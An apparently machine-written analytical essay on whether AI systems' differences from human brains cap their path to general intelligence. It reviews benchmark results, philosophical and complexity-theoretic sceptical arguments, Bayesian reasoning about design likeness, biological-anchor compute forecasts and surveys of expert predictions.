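GPT-6 Astra learned each game quickly, but it had first trained on more than ten thousand times as much text as a person encounters by their late teens. Buckner points out that people also learn from a constant stream of sights and sounds, which narrows this gap but doesn't close it. Even if we count practice as well as text, today's leading models learn far less from each example than people do.

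Some researchers are trying to find out how little data a network needs. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a small Transformer trained from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles. It took an hour and a half on one graphics card and solved 44% of a public set of puzzles from the first ARC-AGI test, but only 7% from the second. Faisal reports that in the 2026 competition a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for the second test. Both networks are very small by current standards, and their results suggest that a system can learn abstract rules without reading most of the Internet, although these networks solve only one kind of puzzle.

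Neural networks need much more data than people do, probably because of how they learn. This matters little in subjects with a vast written record, or where a system can produce its own practice, as AlphaZero did by playing itself. It could matter a great deal for a rare disease, a language with few written texts, or a craft that people learn by hand and never write down. Larger models reduce the problem by learning rarer things from the same text, and a system that learns new tasks quickly after training may need fewer examples of each.

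### Learning after training

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so it begins each task with the same skills it had the day before. A person who starts a new job gets better at it for years as the experience changes their brain. Of the weaknesses in this section, the model's failure to learn on the job follows most directly from a difference between how models and brains work.

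Models whose weights don't change during use make up for it by writing things down. Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) describes a competition entry that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules by trying a few actions at a time. They record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files, which remain available after the model runs out of working memory. The weights stay the same throughout. Alexis Fox and others developed another approach, which won first place for a paper in the 2026 competition. It gives the model a complete record of what it has seen and done, and lets it search that record with code.

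Notes are a good substitute for some kinds of learning. They can store a fact, a rule or a working program indefinitely and more exactly than human memory can. They are less obviously a substitute for skill that comes from practice, since someone who has read instructions for playing the violin still cannot play it. A model that depends on notes also has to find the right ones when it needs them and work out what follows from them each time.

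The weights can keep changing after training. Several of the best entries in the 2025 ARC competition used test-time training, adjusting their weights while working on the test puzzles. Companies mostly avoid this with the models they sell because teaching a network something new can damage what it learned before, and a model that changed with each customer would be much harder to check for safety. Fixed weights are partly a choice, but nobody has yet shown a reliable way for a large model to keep learning from its work over months, as an employee does.

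The games in ARC-AGI-3 are a weak test of whether notes can substitute for learning, since an agent finishes them within hours. A job that takes years to learn would be a better test. If notes turn out to be a poor substitute over such long periods, this weakness would come closest to being a permanent limit on systems with fixed weights, but not on AI in general, because a later design could learn as it works.

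### Where each weakness stands

The table gives a judgement on each weakness. Where the latest evidence is old, it says so.

| Weakness | Does it come from a difference in mechanism? | Does it cap ability or make it uneven? | Has it shrunk by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers rely on texture and other shortcuts | Partly, but training matters more than network design | Uneven: accuracy drops when the usual clues are missing | Yes, though the most accurate networks still use some shortcuts |
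| Superhuman Go programs lose to the ring attack | Probably, through self-play that rarely produces such positions | Uneven: normal play stays superhuman, but an opponent can exploit the flaw | Not by 2024, when three defences failed |
| Language models do worse on rare versions of a task | Yes: researchers predicted it from the training, though people have milder versions | Uneven: tools, better instructions and larger models all help | Yes on simple tasks; in mid-2026 models still did worse on long problems with false premises |
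| Language models give confident verdicts on thin evidence | Unclear: it may come from how companies reward answers | Uneven: the models often match people where the evidence is good | Unknown: the 2025 study covers older models |
| Language models fail at unfamiliar games | Partly: much of the early failure came from missing memory | No sign of a cap on the games tested so far | Yes: from below 1% in spring to 100% with memory features, and 81.2% at best without them |
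| Models need far more data than people | Probably, through the way networks learn | Possible cap where data are scarce and a system cannot generate its own | Only partly: small networks have improved, but leading models still need enormous amounts |
| Models do not keep learning after training | Yes, because their weights stay fixed | Possible cap on work that takes months or years to learn, but only for systems with fixed weights | Partly: notes and files work well over hours, but lasting learning is unsolved |

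## Is there something in brains that general intelligence cannot do without?

To show that being unlike the human brain limits AI, a critic has to name a feature of brains that general intelligence requires and that AI systems cannot acquire. One candidate is learning that continues after training, but later AI systems could have it. Other candidates are the four features that clever birds and mammals share, though Güntürkün and colleagues, who proposed them, call the list speculative.

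*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts sceptical arguments about language models by the limit they rely on. Some sceptics argue that no computer could do a given task. Others argue that it would take a computer too long, that a machine could not learn the task from data, or that a neural network could not represent it. The rest argue that comparing language models with people is a category mistake.

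Many of these limits, if real, would apply to every computer, even one running a neuron-by-neuron copy of a human brain. If an argument counts against that copy too, it does not depend on the design of today's AI, and making AI more like the brain would not help.

### A bet that grows on average and ruins most players

Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings, and that mathematics can describe such systems only partly. Computers run mathematical models, so if nobody can build an adequate model of the system, no amount of computing power will reproduce what it does. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they are not claiming that the mind is non-physical.

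The main technical idea in the argument is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, rolling one die 6,000 times and rolling 6,000 dice once both give an average close to 3.5.

Their example of a non-ergodic process is a bet that Ole Peters described. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average of the two is 1.05, so the combined money of a large crowd of players grows by about 5% a round. But someone who keeps playing will win about half the time, and one win and one loss together multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round.

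If everyone starts with $100, then after two rounds a quarter of the players have $225, half have $90 and a quarter have $36. The average is $110.25, yet three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,150, but the typical player has 52 cents.

Landgrebe and Smith see a similar problem in machine learning. Training adjusts a network to do well on average over a set of examples. The mathematical guarantee that it will also do well on new cases holds only if those cases come from the same source as the examples. They think human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that do not repeat the past.

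However, a system can succeed without a guarantee that it will. A student of Spanish has no guarantee of understanding a sentence that nobody has said before, but usually will, because new sentences reuse old words and grammar. Some non-ergodic processes can also be modelled, since a few lines of arithmetic describe the bet exactly. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the bet is a simple case and say that real complex systems are different because they lack recurrent patterns. Their argument then depends on that claim, but human behaviour has many recurrent patterns, including grammar, which they agree language models get mostly right.

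### Can a computer approximate or simulate anything?

Landgrebe and Smith also answer two arguments that a computer must be able to do whatever a brain does. One starts from the universal approximation theorems, proved in 1989. A network with a single hidden layer and enough units can match any continuous function as closely as we like over a bounded range of inputs. Roughly, a few units can make a bump anywhere on a graph, and enough narrow bumps of the right heights will trace any curve. So, the argument goes, if intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, some network can represent it.

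They first reply that the theorems show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them, which is correct and important. They add that the theorems cover only fixed functions over a bounded range, whereas people face an open and shifting range of situations. This is less persuasive, because a woman who answers the same question differently on Monday and Tuesday may still be following a fixed function of everything that has happened to her so far.

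The other argument starts from physics. In 1985 David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. Bishop (2021), a critic of AI, writes that people usually go on to argue that if computers can adequately model the brain, it ought to be possible to program them to act like minds.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that simulating a brain would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> particles, as well as the surroundings they interact with. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one path of a non-ergodic system, so it could not predict an open environment.

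The first two replies are fair. Nobody can now build AI by simulating a brain particle by particle, but AI companies are not trying to. The third reply counts equally against real brains, which also follow one path and cannot predict an open environment. An exact simulation of a person would respond as that person would, which would be enough for general intelligence.

### Would the argument rule out brains too?

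Two philosophers have criticised the 2022 book in which Landgrebe and Smith first set out their case at length. One of them, Jonathan Simon, restates part of that case in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024): people cope with complex systems that nobody can model accurately, but a computer could cope with them only by modelling them accurately, so brains are not computers.

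Simon thinks "cope" has two meanings here. If it means doing as well as someone with accurate models would, people do not cope, since nobody can tell in March whether it will rain on a given day in June. If it means getting by, as we do by carrying an umbrella, a computer could also get by without an accurate model.

Rapaport (2023) points out in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that human drivers lack the kind of reliability that Landgrebe and Smith want from self-driving cars, which is the kind that mathematical proof provides. He would judge the cars by whether the number of serious accidents had fallen. He also argues that an AI system does not need to copy anyone's brain in full detail, because it only has to get within the range of human ability. Thinking depends on leaving things out, since an animal that sensed everything around it would be overwhelmed by irrelevant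 detail.

Rapaport also separates two claims that the book runs together, that no known mathematics can fully model complex systems and that no mathematics ever could. The book argues for the first in detail, but supports the second largely by citing the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the kind of impossibility Alan Turing established when he proved that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. But they offer no such proof. Rapaport compares them to someone who argues that no ladder could reach the moon and overlooks rockets.

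Brains also learn from a limited past. Evolution shaped them in environments that have mostly disappeared, and each person learns from a single life. Yet people can still handle new situations, such as learning to drive. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". But adults have had decades of preparation, and newborns, who have had the least, can cope with very little. Brains must have some way of generalising from a limited past, but Landgrebe and Smith have not shown what it is or why a computer could not have it.

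Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests on fresh, withheld material will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training. The open problems that AI systems solved in 2026 are such a test, because no training text could contain a proof that nobody had found. They could reply that mathematics is what they call a logic system, one that explicit equations can capture, and that the real test is open-ended conversation and adaptation. That reply would protect their theory, but they would have to give up the general prediction.

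### Is human behaviour too hard to learn from examples?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation. They say that building a human-like system by learning from examples is still intractable, meaning that the time required grows so fast with the complexity of the situations the system must handle that nobody could ever finish.

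They imagine an engineer who collects pairs, each made up of a situation and something a person might do in it, and who looks for a program that behaves in the same way. They make several assumptions that favour the engineer:

- The examples contain no errors, and the engineer can sample them at random.
- The engineer can use any method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- A suitable program exists and fits in the available memory.
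- The program only has to beat chance by a small margin, and the engineer only needs a small probability of finding it.

The margin over chance can be tiny. Suppose five of 100 possible behaviours suit a situation, so a random choice is right 5% of the time. If describing a situation takes 100 binary digits, a program that was right 5.01% of the time could pass.

The proof relies on a puzzle that Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be NP-hard. This means that a fast method for solving it would also solve a huge family of other problems for which almost no expert expects a fast method. The solver gets example inputs labelled 0 or 1 and must decide whether some short, fast program always predicts the label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

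Suppose the engineer had a fast way to learn human behaviour from examples. We could give this method the puzzle's inputs as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", then test the program it produced on fresh examples. If the program beat a coin toss, the first case would be true, and if the method failed after many attempts, the second would almost certainly be true. The method would solve Hirahara's puzzle quickly, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists. They say any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that differs from people in a vast number of situations.

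Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in the proof. The puzzle's examples can come from almost any source, including a cryptographic function designed to look random. Human behaviour is much more regular; people's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on random-looking examples, so the proof shows only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

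Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by applying it to the photographs in ImageNet instead of human behaviour. The proof would then imply that no network can learn to name the objects in the photographs, though networks have done so since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Successful learners have an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favour certain kinds of solution, which may suit the task. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour intractable to learn, not that it is easy to learn.

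Such results can be a poor guide to what works in practice. According to *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026), Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that deciding whether a network with only two hidden units can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete. But their theorem is about the worst case, and engineers routinely train networks with billions of weights.

Even a sound version of the theorem by van Rooij and colleagues would mainly be about how humanlike a program is. Its test is how often a program does what a person might do, so a machine that solved problems better than anyone, but in ways no person would, could fail. The formal problem does not measure ability separately, although van Rooij and colleagues present the result as covering human-level ability too.

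Children also learn human behaviour from examples, and from far fewer than a language model gets. A defender of the theorem could credit a head start from evolution, but evolution had to find that head start by trial and error, and *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* points out that a good rule of thumb can exist without a process of adaptation being able to find it. Since evolution did produce us, the real world is probably much easier to learn from than the worst case, which should make engineers' task easier too.

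If the theorem worked, it would apply to any network that learned from examples of behaviour, even one designed like a brain, though not to a program copied from a scanned brain.

### Can people see truths that no computer can prove?

Another argument uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any consistent set of axioms and rules that covers arithmetic and that a computer could apply, Gödel showed how to construct a statement that amounts to "These rules cannot prove this statement." If the rules proved it, they would contradict themselves. Since the rules are consistent, they cannot prove it, so the statement is true.

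The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that, for any set of rules, people can see the truth of some statement that a machine following those rules cannot prove. He concluded that no machine is equivalent to a human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in 1989 and 1994, and proposed that brains use physical processes that no computer can calculate. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) still relies on Lucas and Penrose to argue that the mind is not a computer.

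The argument's weak point is its premise that people can always see that the statement is true, which Simon also calls problematic. We know that it is true only if we know that the rules are consistent, and we can easily be wrong about that. The logician Gottlob Frege trusted his own axioms until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. If a mathematician's reasoning follows some enormous set of rules, she could not write them all down, let alone be sure that they never conflict. She can prove that the statement is true if the rules are consistent, but a computer can prove that too.

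The argument also has little bearing on practical ability. Simon notes that coping with the world might require only computable skills, even if people could see truths that computers could not prove. Much of what people call mathematical insight evidently does not need a non-computable process either. According to Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), a language model solved a 60-year-old Erdős problem in less than a page, and the main idea came from the model rather than its user, an amateur named Liam Price.

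If Penrose were right, even a neuron-by-neuron copy of a brain running on an ordinary computer could not match human intelligence. Current AI designs would have the same limit as the most brain-like program possible.

### Does intelligence need a body?

Melanie Mitchell's 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* lists four fallacies in thinking about AI, including the idea that intelligence is all in the brain. She argues that human thought is bound up with the senses, movement and emotion, so matching the brain's computing power would not be enough for human-level AI. On this view, our imaginary copy of a brain might also fail if it had no body.

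Chen and colleagues reply that critics apply this requirement only to AI. In a passage that Daily Nous reproduces, they say people would attribute intelligence to an alien who communicated by radio or to a brain kept alive in a vat. They also give Stephen Hawking as a real example.

These examples show that someone can be intelligent without moving much, but not that intelligence can develop without a body. Hawking could walk and use his hands until he was a young man, the alien presumably has a body of some kind, and a brain in a vat would need signals from somewhere. The Irish writer Christopher Nolan is a better example because he was severely disabled from birth. He had cerebral palsy, could hardly move, and typed with a stick attached to his head, and he won a major British book prize in the 1980s. His case is good evidence that intelligence can develop without skilled movement, although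 he could see, hear and feel, and people responded to him.

The most plausible requirement for general intelligence is feedback from an environment, as Will Conner argued. Babies get it through their bodies, but software can get it by running a program and reading the error message. Language models now learn partly by attempting problems and getting feedback on whether they succeeded. This experience is narrow and may leave out much of what people learn from handling things.

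Landgrebe and Smith think machines can never acquire practical intelligence, which works below the level of consciousness, because no suitable training data could ever be available. This would be a serious problem if machines could learn only from written records, but a robot that tries to pick up a cup and drops it produces data that nobody had to write down. Robots may need far more attempts than a child does, but that would make learning slower and more expensive rather than impossible.

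This proposal depends more directly than the earlier ones on how current AI systems differ from people. It is also the easiest to address by changing the design, since engineers can give a system cameras, arms and a place to practise.

### Several requirements at once

General intelligence may have several separate requirements. Bakshi groups twenty-three proposed requirements into eight clusters and argues that none reduces to another. The evidence for each comes from several disciplines. For symbol grounding, AI researchers ask whether a model's tokens connect to anything except other tokens, and anthropologists observe that people build concepts by handling the things that words refer to. A lawyer would add that someone whose words had no link to the shared world could not be a witness or sign a contract. Bakshi concludes that no single advance can produce AGI, because progress on one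 requirement is not progress on the others.

If this is right, general intelligence could be much harder than success on any one test suggests. If a future system had a 90% chance of meeting each of the twenty-three requirements, and those chances were independent, it would have only about a 9% chance of meeting them all.

But Bakshi's requirements are probably not independent in that sense. One process can meet requirements of different kinds, as evolution produced both lungs and legs. The same training might improve a system on many of them. Developers can also make several advances at once, and have already combined language models with images, tools, notes and practice on tasks.

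Bakshi defines general intelligence without reference to any material or mechanism, and cites Fodor's argument that different physical systems can realise the same higher-level property to support the claim that the requirements are separate. By that reasoning, even if every requirement on the list were necessary, a machine could satisfy each one without working like a brain.

Bakshi also treats the listed requirements as candidates. The paper examines six in depth and leaves seventeen for further study. Bakshi accepts that some may prove less fundamental than they look, and that designs already in development may meet some of them. The paper makes five predictions and names a family of tests for each, along with a result that would count against it, so other researchers can check whether the requirements hold AI back.

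## How much should unlikeness count in an AI forecast?

No critic has yet proved that general intelligence needs something only brains have. Even without such proof, AI systems' differences from brains might still be evidence that they are less likely to become generally intelligent. How strong that evidence is depends on how many workable designs are unlike brains.

### From 50% to 52%

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much a fact should change a belief. It compares the probability of the fact if the belief is true with its probability if the belief is false. If the two probabilities are equal, the fact is not evidence for or against the belief.

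Suppose, for illustration, that there are 200 possible AI designs, half of which have a ceiling below general intelligence. Of the 100 designs with a ceiling, 99 are unlike brains, and so are 90 of the 100 without one. That makes 189 designs that are unlike brains, of which 99, or 52.4%, have a ceiling. If all we know about a system is that it is unlike a brain, our estimate of the chance that it has a ceiling should rise from 50% to about 52%.

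The rise is small because nearly all designs, good or bad, are unlike brains. A critic could dispute the figure of 90. If only 20 of the 100 designs without a ceiling were unlike brains, the chance of a ceiling would rise to 83%. Shapiro's view that only a few kinds of brain could produce abilities like ours implies a low figure like this. Crows, which have some of the abilities of apes but no neocortex, are evidence for a higher figure, and so are the machines that have beaten people at chess and Go by methods unlike the brain's. But these cases cover only parts of general intelligence, and nobody can count the possible designs. A cautious forecaster might choose 60, which gives a 62% chance of a ceiling.

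The forecast also depends on the starting estimate. With the original figures, learning that a system is unlike a brain multiplies the odds of a ceiling by 1.1. Someone who thought a ceiling was 20% likely should move to about 22%, and someone who thought it was 80% likely should move to about 81%. If two people disagree strongly about the future of AI, learning that it is unlike the brain will do little to narrow their disagreement.

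### Evidence that would count for more

A lasting failure tied to a named missing ingredient would count for much more. For example, a critic might say that a system with fixed weights cannot master a job that takes years to learn, and several generations of larger models might then fail at such jobs. If we would see this failure in 60% of systems with a ceiling and 10% of systems without one (again, invented figures), it would multiply the odds of a ceiling by six and raise its probability from 52% to about 87%.

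The same rule lowers the chance of a ceiling from 52% to about 33% if later models overcome the failure. Anyone who becomes more sceptical when a model fails at a task should become less sceptical when its successor succeeds. The scores below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in the spring of 2026 lost most of their value as evidence for the sceptics within six months.

The critic has to predict the failure before seeing the result, as Hofstadter did with chess, because every system fails at something.

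### When test results are enough

Suppose we want to know whether a calculator can multiply three-digit numbers. We could study its circuits or give it 1,000 random problems. A calculator that gets just 1% of such problems wrong would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of answering all 1,000 correctly. If ours did so, we would learn almost nothing more about this ability from its circuits, because they mattered only as a clue to what it would do.

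Once a language model has proved a theorem, we don't need to ask whether its mechanism allows it to. Knowing how a system works is still useful when the tests differ from the conditions we care about. Millions of ordinary games would not have revealed the Go program KataGo's weakness to the ring attack, but its training by self-play was a clue to where to look.

Test results also mislead when the questions or answers have appeared in a model's training text. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe evidence of this contamination in many widely used tests. They add that the leading tests often become so easy within two years of release that they no longer distinguish between models. They recommend tests that add new questions every month, create them on the spot or keep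 them under strict access controls. Landgrebe and Smith, who expect machines to fail on new material, also want such tests.

Performance on long tasks is harder to forecast. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long they take a person. By April 2026 the best models could complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time. But nobody can test a six-month-old model on a job that takes five years, and success at short tasks may not carry over. Suppose one system gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. They perform about equally well on a single step, but over 200 steps, if neither can correct a mistake, the first finishes without an error 13% of the time and the second 82%.

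People make many mistakes in a long project and fix most of them, as AI agents sometimes do. Success over months therefore depends heavily on noticing errors and learning from them. For forecasting such work, it is more useful to know that a model's weights stay fixed after training than that the model is unlike a brain.

### Why likeness would tell us more

Of the 200 imaginary designs, only eleven are like brains, and one of those has a ceiling. Learning that a design is like a brain cuts the chance of a ceiling from 50% to 9%, but learning that it is unlike a brain raises the chance by only two points.

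Brain-like designs deserve good odds of reaching human-level intelligence because the human brain is the only system that has certainly done so. An exact working copy of a brain should be able to do what the original does. Copying only a few features makes success much less certain, since nobody knows which features matter.

Birds gave the inventors of aircraft the same kind of assurance. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. Their example was good evidence that some flying machine could work, but it gave little reason to doubt one with a propeller. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* argues that evolution tends to produce complex, efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would be good enough for human purposes. The brain's complexity is therefore weak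 evidence that a machine needs to be as complex.

Unlikeness also gives us no reason to expect a ceiling at the human level in particular. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) notes that greater intelligence can require more energy and a slower childhood, and that evolution was not directed at intelligence. Human ability roughly reflects how such drawbacks balanced against the benefits for our ancestors. A machine that runs on hundreds of watts and has no childhood faces different tradeoffs, so its limits, if any, will probably be different. Shulman and Bostrom think AI is unlikely to be at the human level in everything at once, except perhaps by closely copying a brain, because software was already far better than people in many fields.

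### What evolution's record adds

Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too, and before long. If intelligence is easy to find, many designs probably work, and a large share of them could be unlike brains.

Shulman and Bostrom point out a problem with this argument, called an observation selection effect. Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life. Anyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must still live on a planet where it did. The same is true if intelligence appears on most planets with life. So by Bayes' rule, we can't infer how hard it was from the fact that it evolved here alone.

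Philosophers disagree about whether that is the right way to reason. Suppose God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and 1,000 if it lands tails, and you know only that you are one of the people created. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, heads and tails are still equally likely. Some philosophers add the Self-Indication Assumption, which favours possibilities that contain more people like you, so tails is 100 times as likely as heads. On this view, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom show that even if the other evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts this view should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolution was not that hard.

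Without the Self-Indication Assumption, we need evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve that our own existence does not guarantee. Octopuses and crows provide some, because they are not our ancestors, and we could have existed even if they had not been clever. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that it was probably not extremely hard to get from the first simple nervous systems to fairly complex brains. They also say we do not know whether those animals' methods could be scaled up to human intelligence, since some methods, such as a chess program's, do not extend to other tasks. All these animals also inherited neurons, which may have been very hard to evolve.

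The timing of our appearance is also evidence about how many very unlikely steps intelligence required. Suppose it required several, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the few planets where they all happened in time, they would tend to be spread evenly over the habitable period, with a similar gap between the last step and the end of the period. On the estimates Shulman and Bostrom use, we appeared about four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period. The chance that every step falls in the first four-fifths is 0.8 raised to the number of steps, which is 21% for seven steps and about 1% for twenty, so there were probably not many.

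They also infer that at most one such step has happened in the six million years since our line split from that of chimpanzees. Language, science and mathematics all appeared in that time, so they probably did not require a long series of wildly improbable changes to an ape's brain. But the timing cannot rule out a single improbable step, and one would be enough for a critic who thinks the human brain has one special ingredient.

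### The brain as a measure of computing power

Some forecasters use the brain to estimate how much computing AI will need, without assuming that AI will work like a brain. The best-known attempt is a draft report from 2020 by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Cotra treats the brain as a "proof of concept" and asks how much computing it took to "train" one. She then estimates when someone will be able to afford that much. She was forecasting transformative AI, a model whose effects would be at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution.

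Since nobody knows how to count the brain's training, Cotra used six estimates, or biological anchors, and gave each a weight:

| What the estimate is based on | Arithmetic operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| A network with a brain's processing power that learns from short tasks (up to about 17 minutes) | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% |
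| A network with a brain's processing power and as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| A network with a brain's processing power that learns from medium tasks (up to about 12 days) | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| A network with a brain's processing power that learns from long tasks (up to about 32 years) | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% |
| What all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

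The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every estimate is far too low. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050.

That date now looks too late, mainly because computing power and algorithms improved faster than Cotra expected. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post from February 2026, describes a check by John Crox using newer data. Cotra had expected the computing available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her largest mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. She had relied mostly on one study of image classifiers, for which researchers had already found the easy improvements, and she said at the time that this was the part she had looked into least.

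In a simplified calculation, the growth rate changes the forecast by about ten years. GPT-3 took about 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, and the anchor with the most weight requires 300 billion times as many. Starting from 2020, reaching that takes about 21 years if growth is 3.6 times a year and about 11 years if it is 10.7 times a year. Crox reran Tom Davidson's later version of the model with the newer figures and got a date of 2030.

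If AI systems are so unlike brains that they need ten times as much computing to learn the same things, that would delay them by about a year at the recent rate of growth. Inefficiency would limit what AI can eventually do only if the extra computing needed were more than anyone could ever supply.

Critics have objected to the whole method. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that comparisons with biology reveal very little about when AI will arrive, and that researchers would probably find a new approach that made the calculation irrelevant. The blogger Nostalgebraist warned that an elaborate model can depend on one or two guesses. According to Astral Codex Ten, this warning was right, but no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared, and keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the result.

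The critics still have a point about the anchors, which range over thirteen powers of ten. So far events have tested only Cotra's forecast of how fast computing would grow. Nobody can check her estimates of how much computing is needed until someone builds the system. Some later forecasters have based their forecasts on measured performance instead of the brain. The AI Futures Project, for example, used the length of coding tasks that models can complete to predict when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

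### What researchers and forecasters expected

AAAI (2025), a leading scientific society for AI research, surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. According to van der Weij's online summary, 67% of respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies. The 24 researchers behind the report listed weaknesses of current systems, including long-term planning, continual learning and memory for particular events, according to The Decoder.

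The 76% figure reflects judgements about scaling, not about whether AI in general can match people. A researcher could give that answer because they think AI lacks something brains have, or because they expect money and data to run out first. It is also debatable whether a system with tools, notes and practice with feedback still counts as a "current approach".

Other surveys have asked for dates. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than the 2022 median. The same researchers gave a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour, although a machine that was better than people at every task could presumably do every job. Because the answers vary by 69 years with the wording, they are weak evidence about the date, and weaker evidence about whether there is a limit to what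 AI can do.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared about 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
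|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
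| AI solves an unsolved maths problem, such as a Millennium problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters on both tests but still guessed far too low. Todd also gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem like those in the last row by the end of 2027, partly because Todd expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and coming up with new ideas. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or the size of the economy.

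The maths forecast is the most relevant to the AAAI survey, because the two polls questioned AI researchers within months of each other. Experts who were wrong by nearly thirty years about one ability could also be wrong about general intelligence. But Todd scored forecasts of how fast AI would improve, and a system can improve faster than anyone expected and still stop short of general intelligence. The 76% may be right, but their view would deserve more weight if they had named tasks that scaled-up systems would still fail at by a given date.
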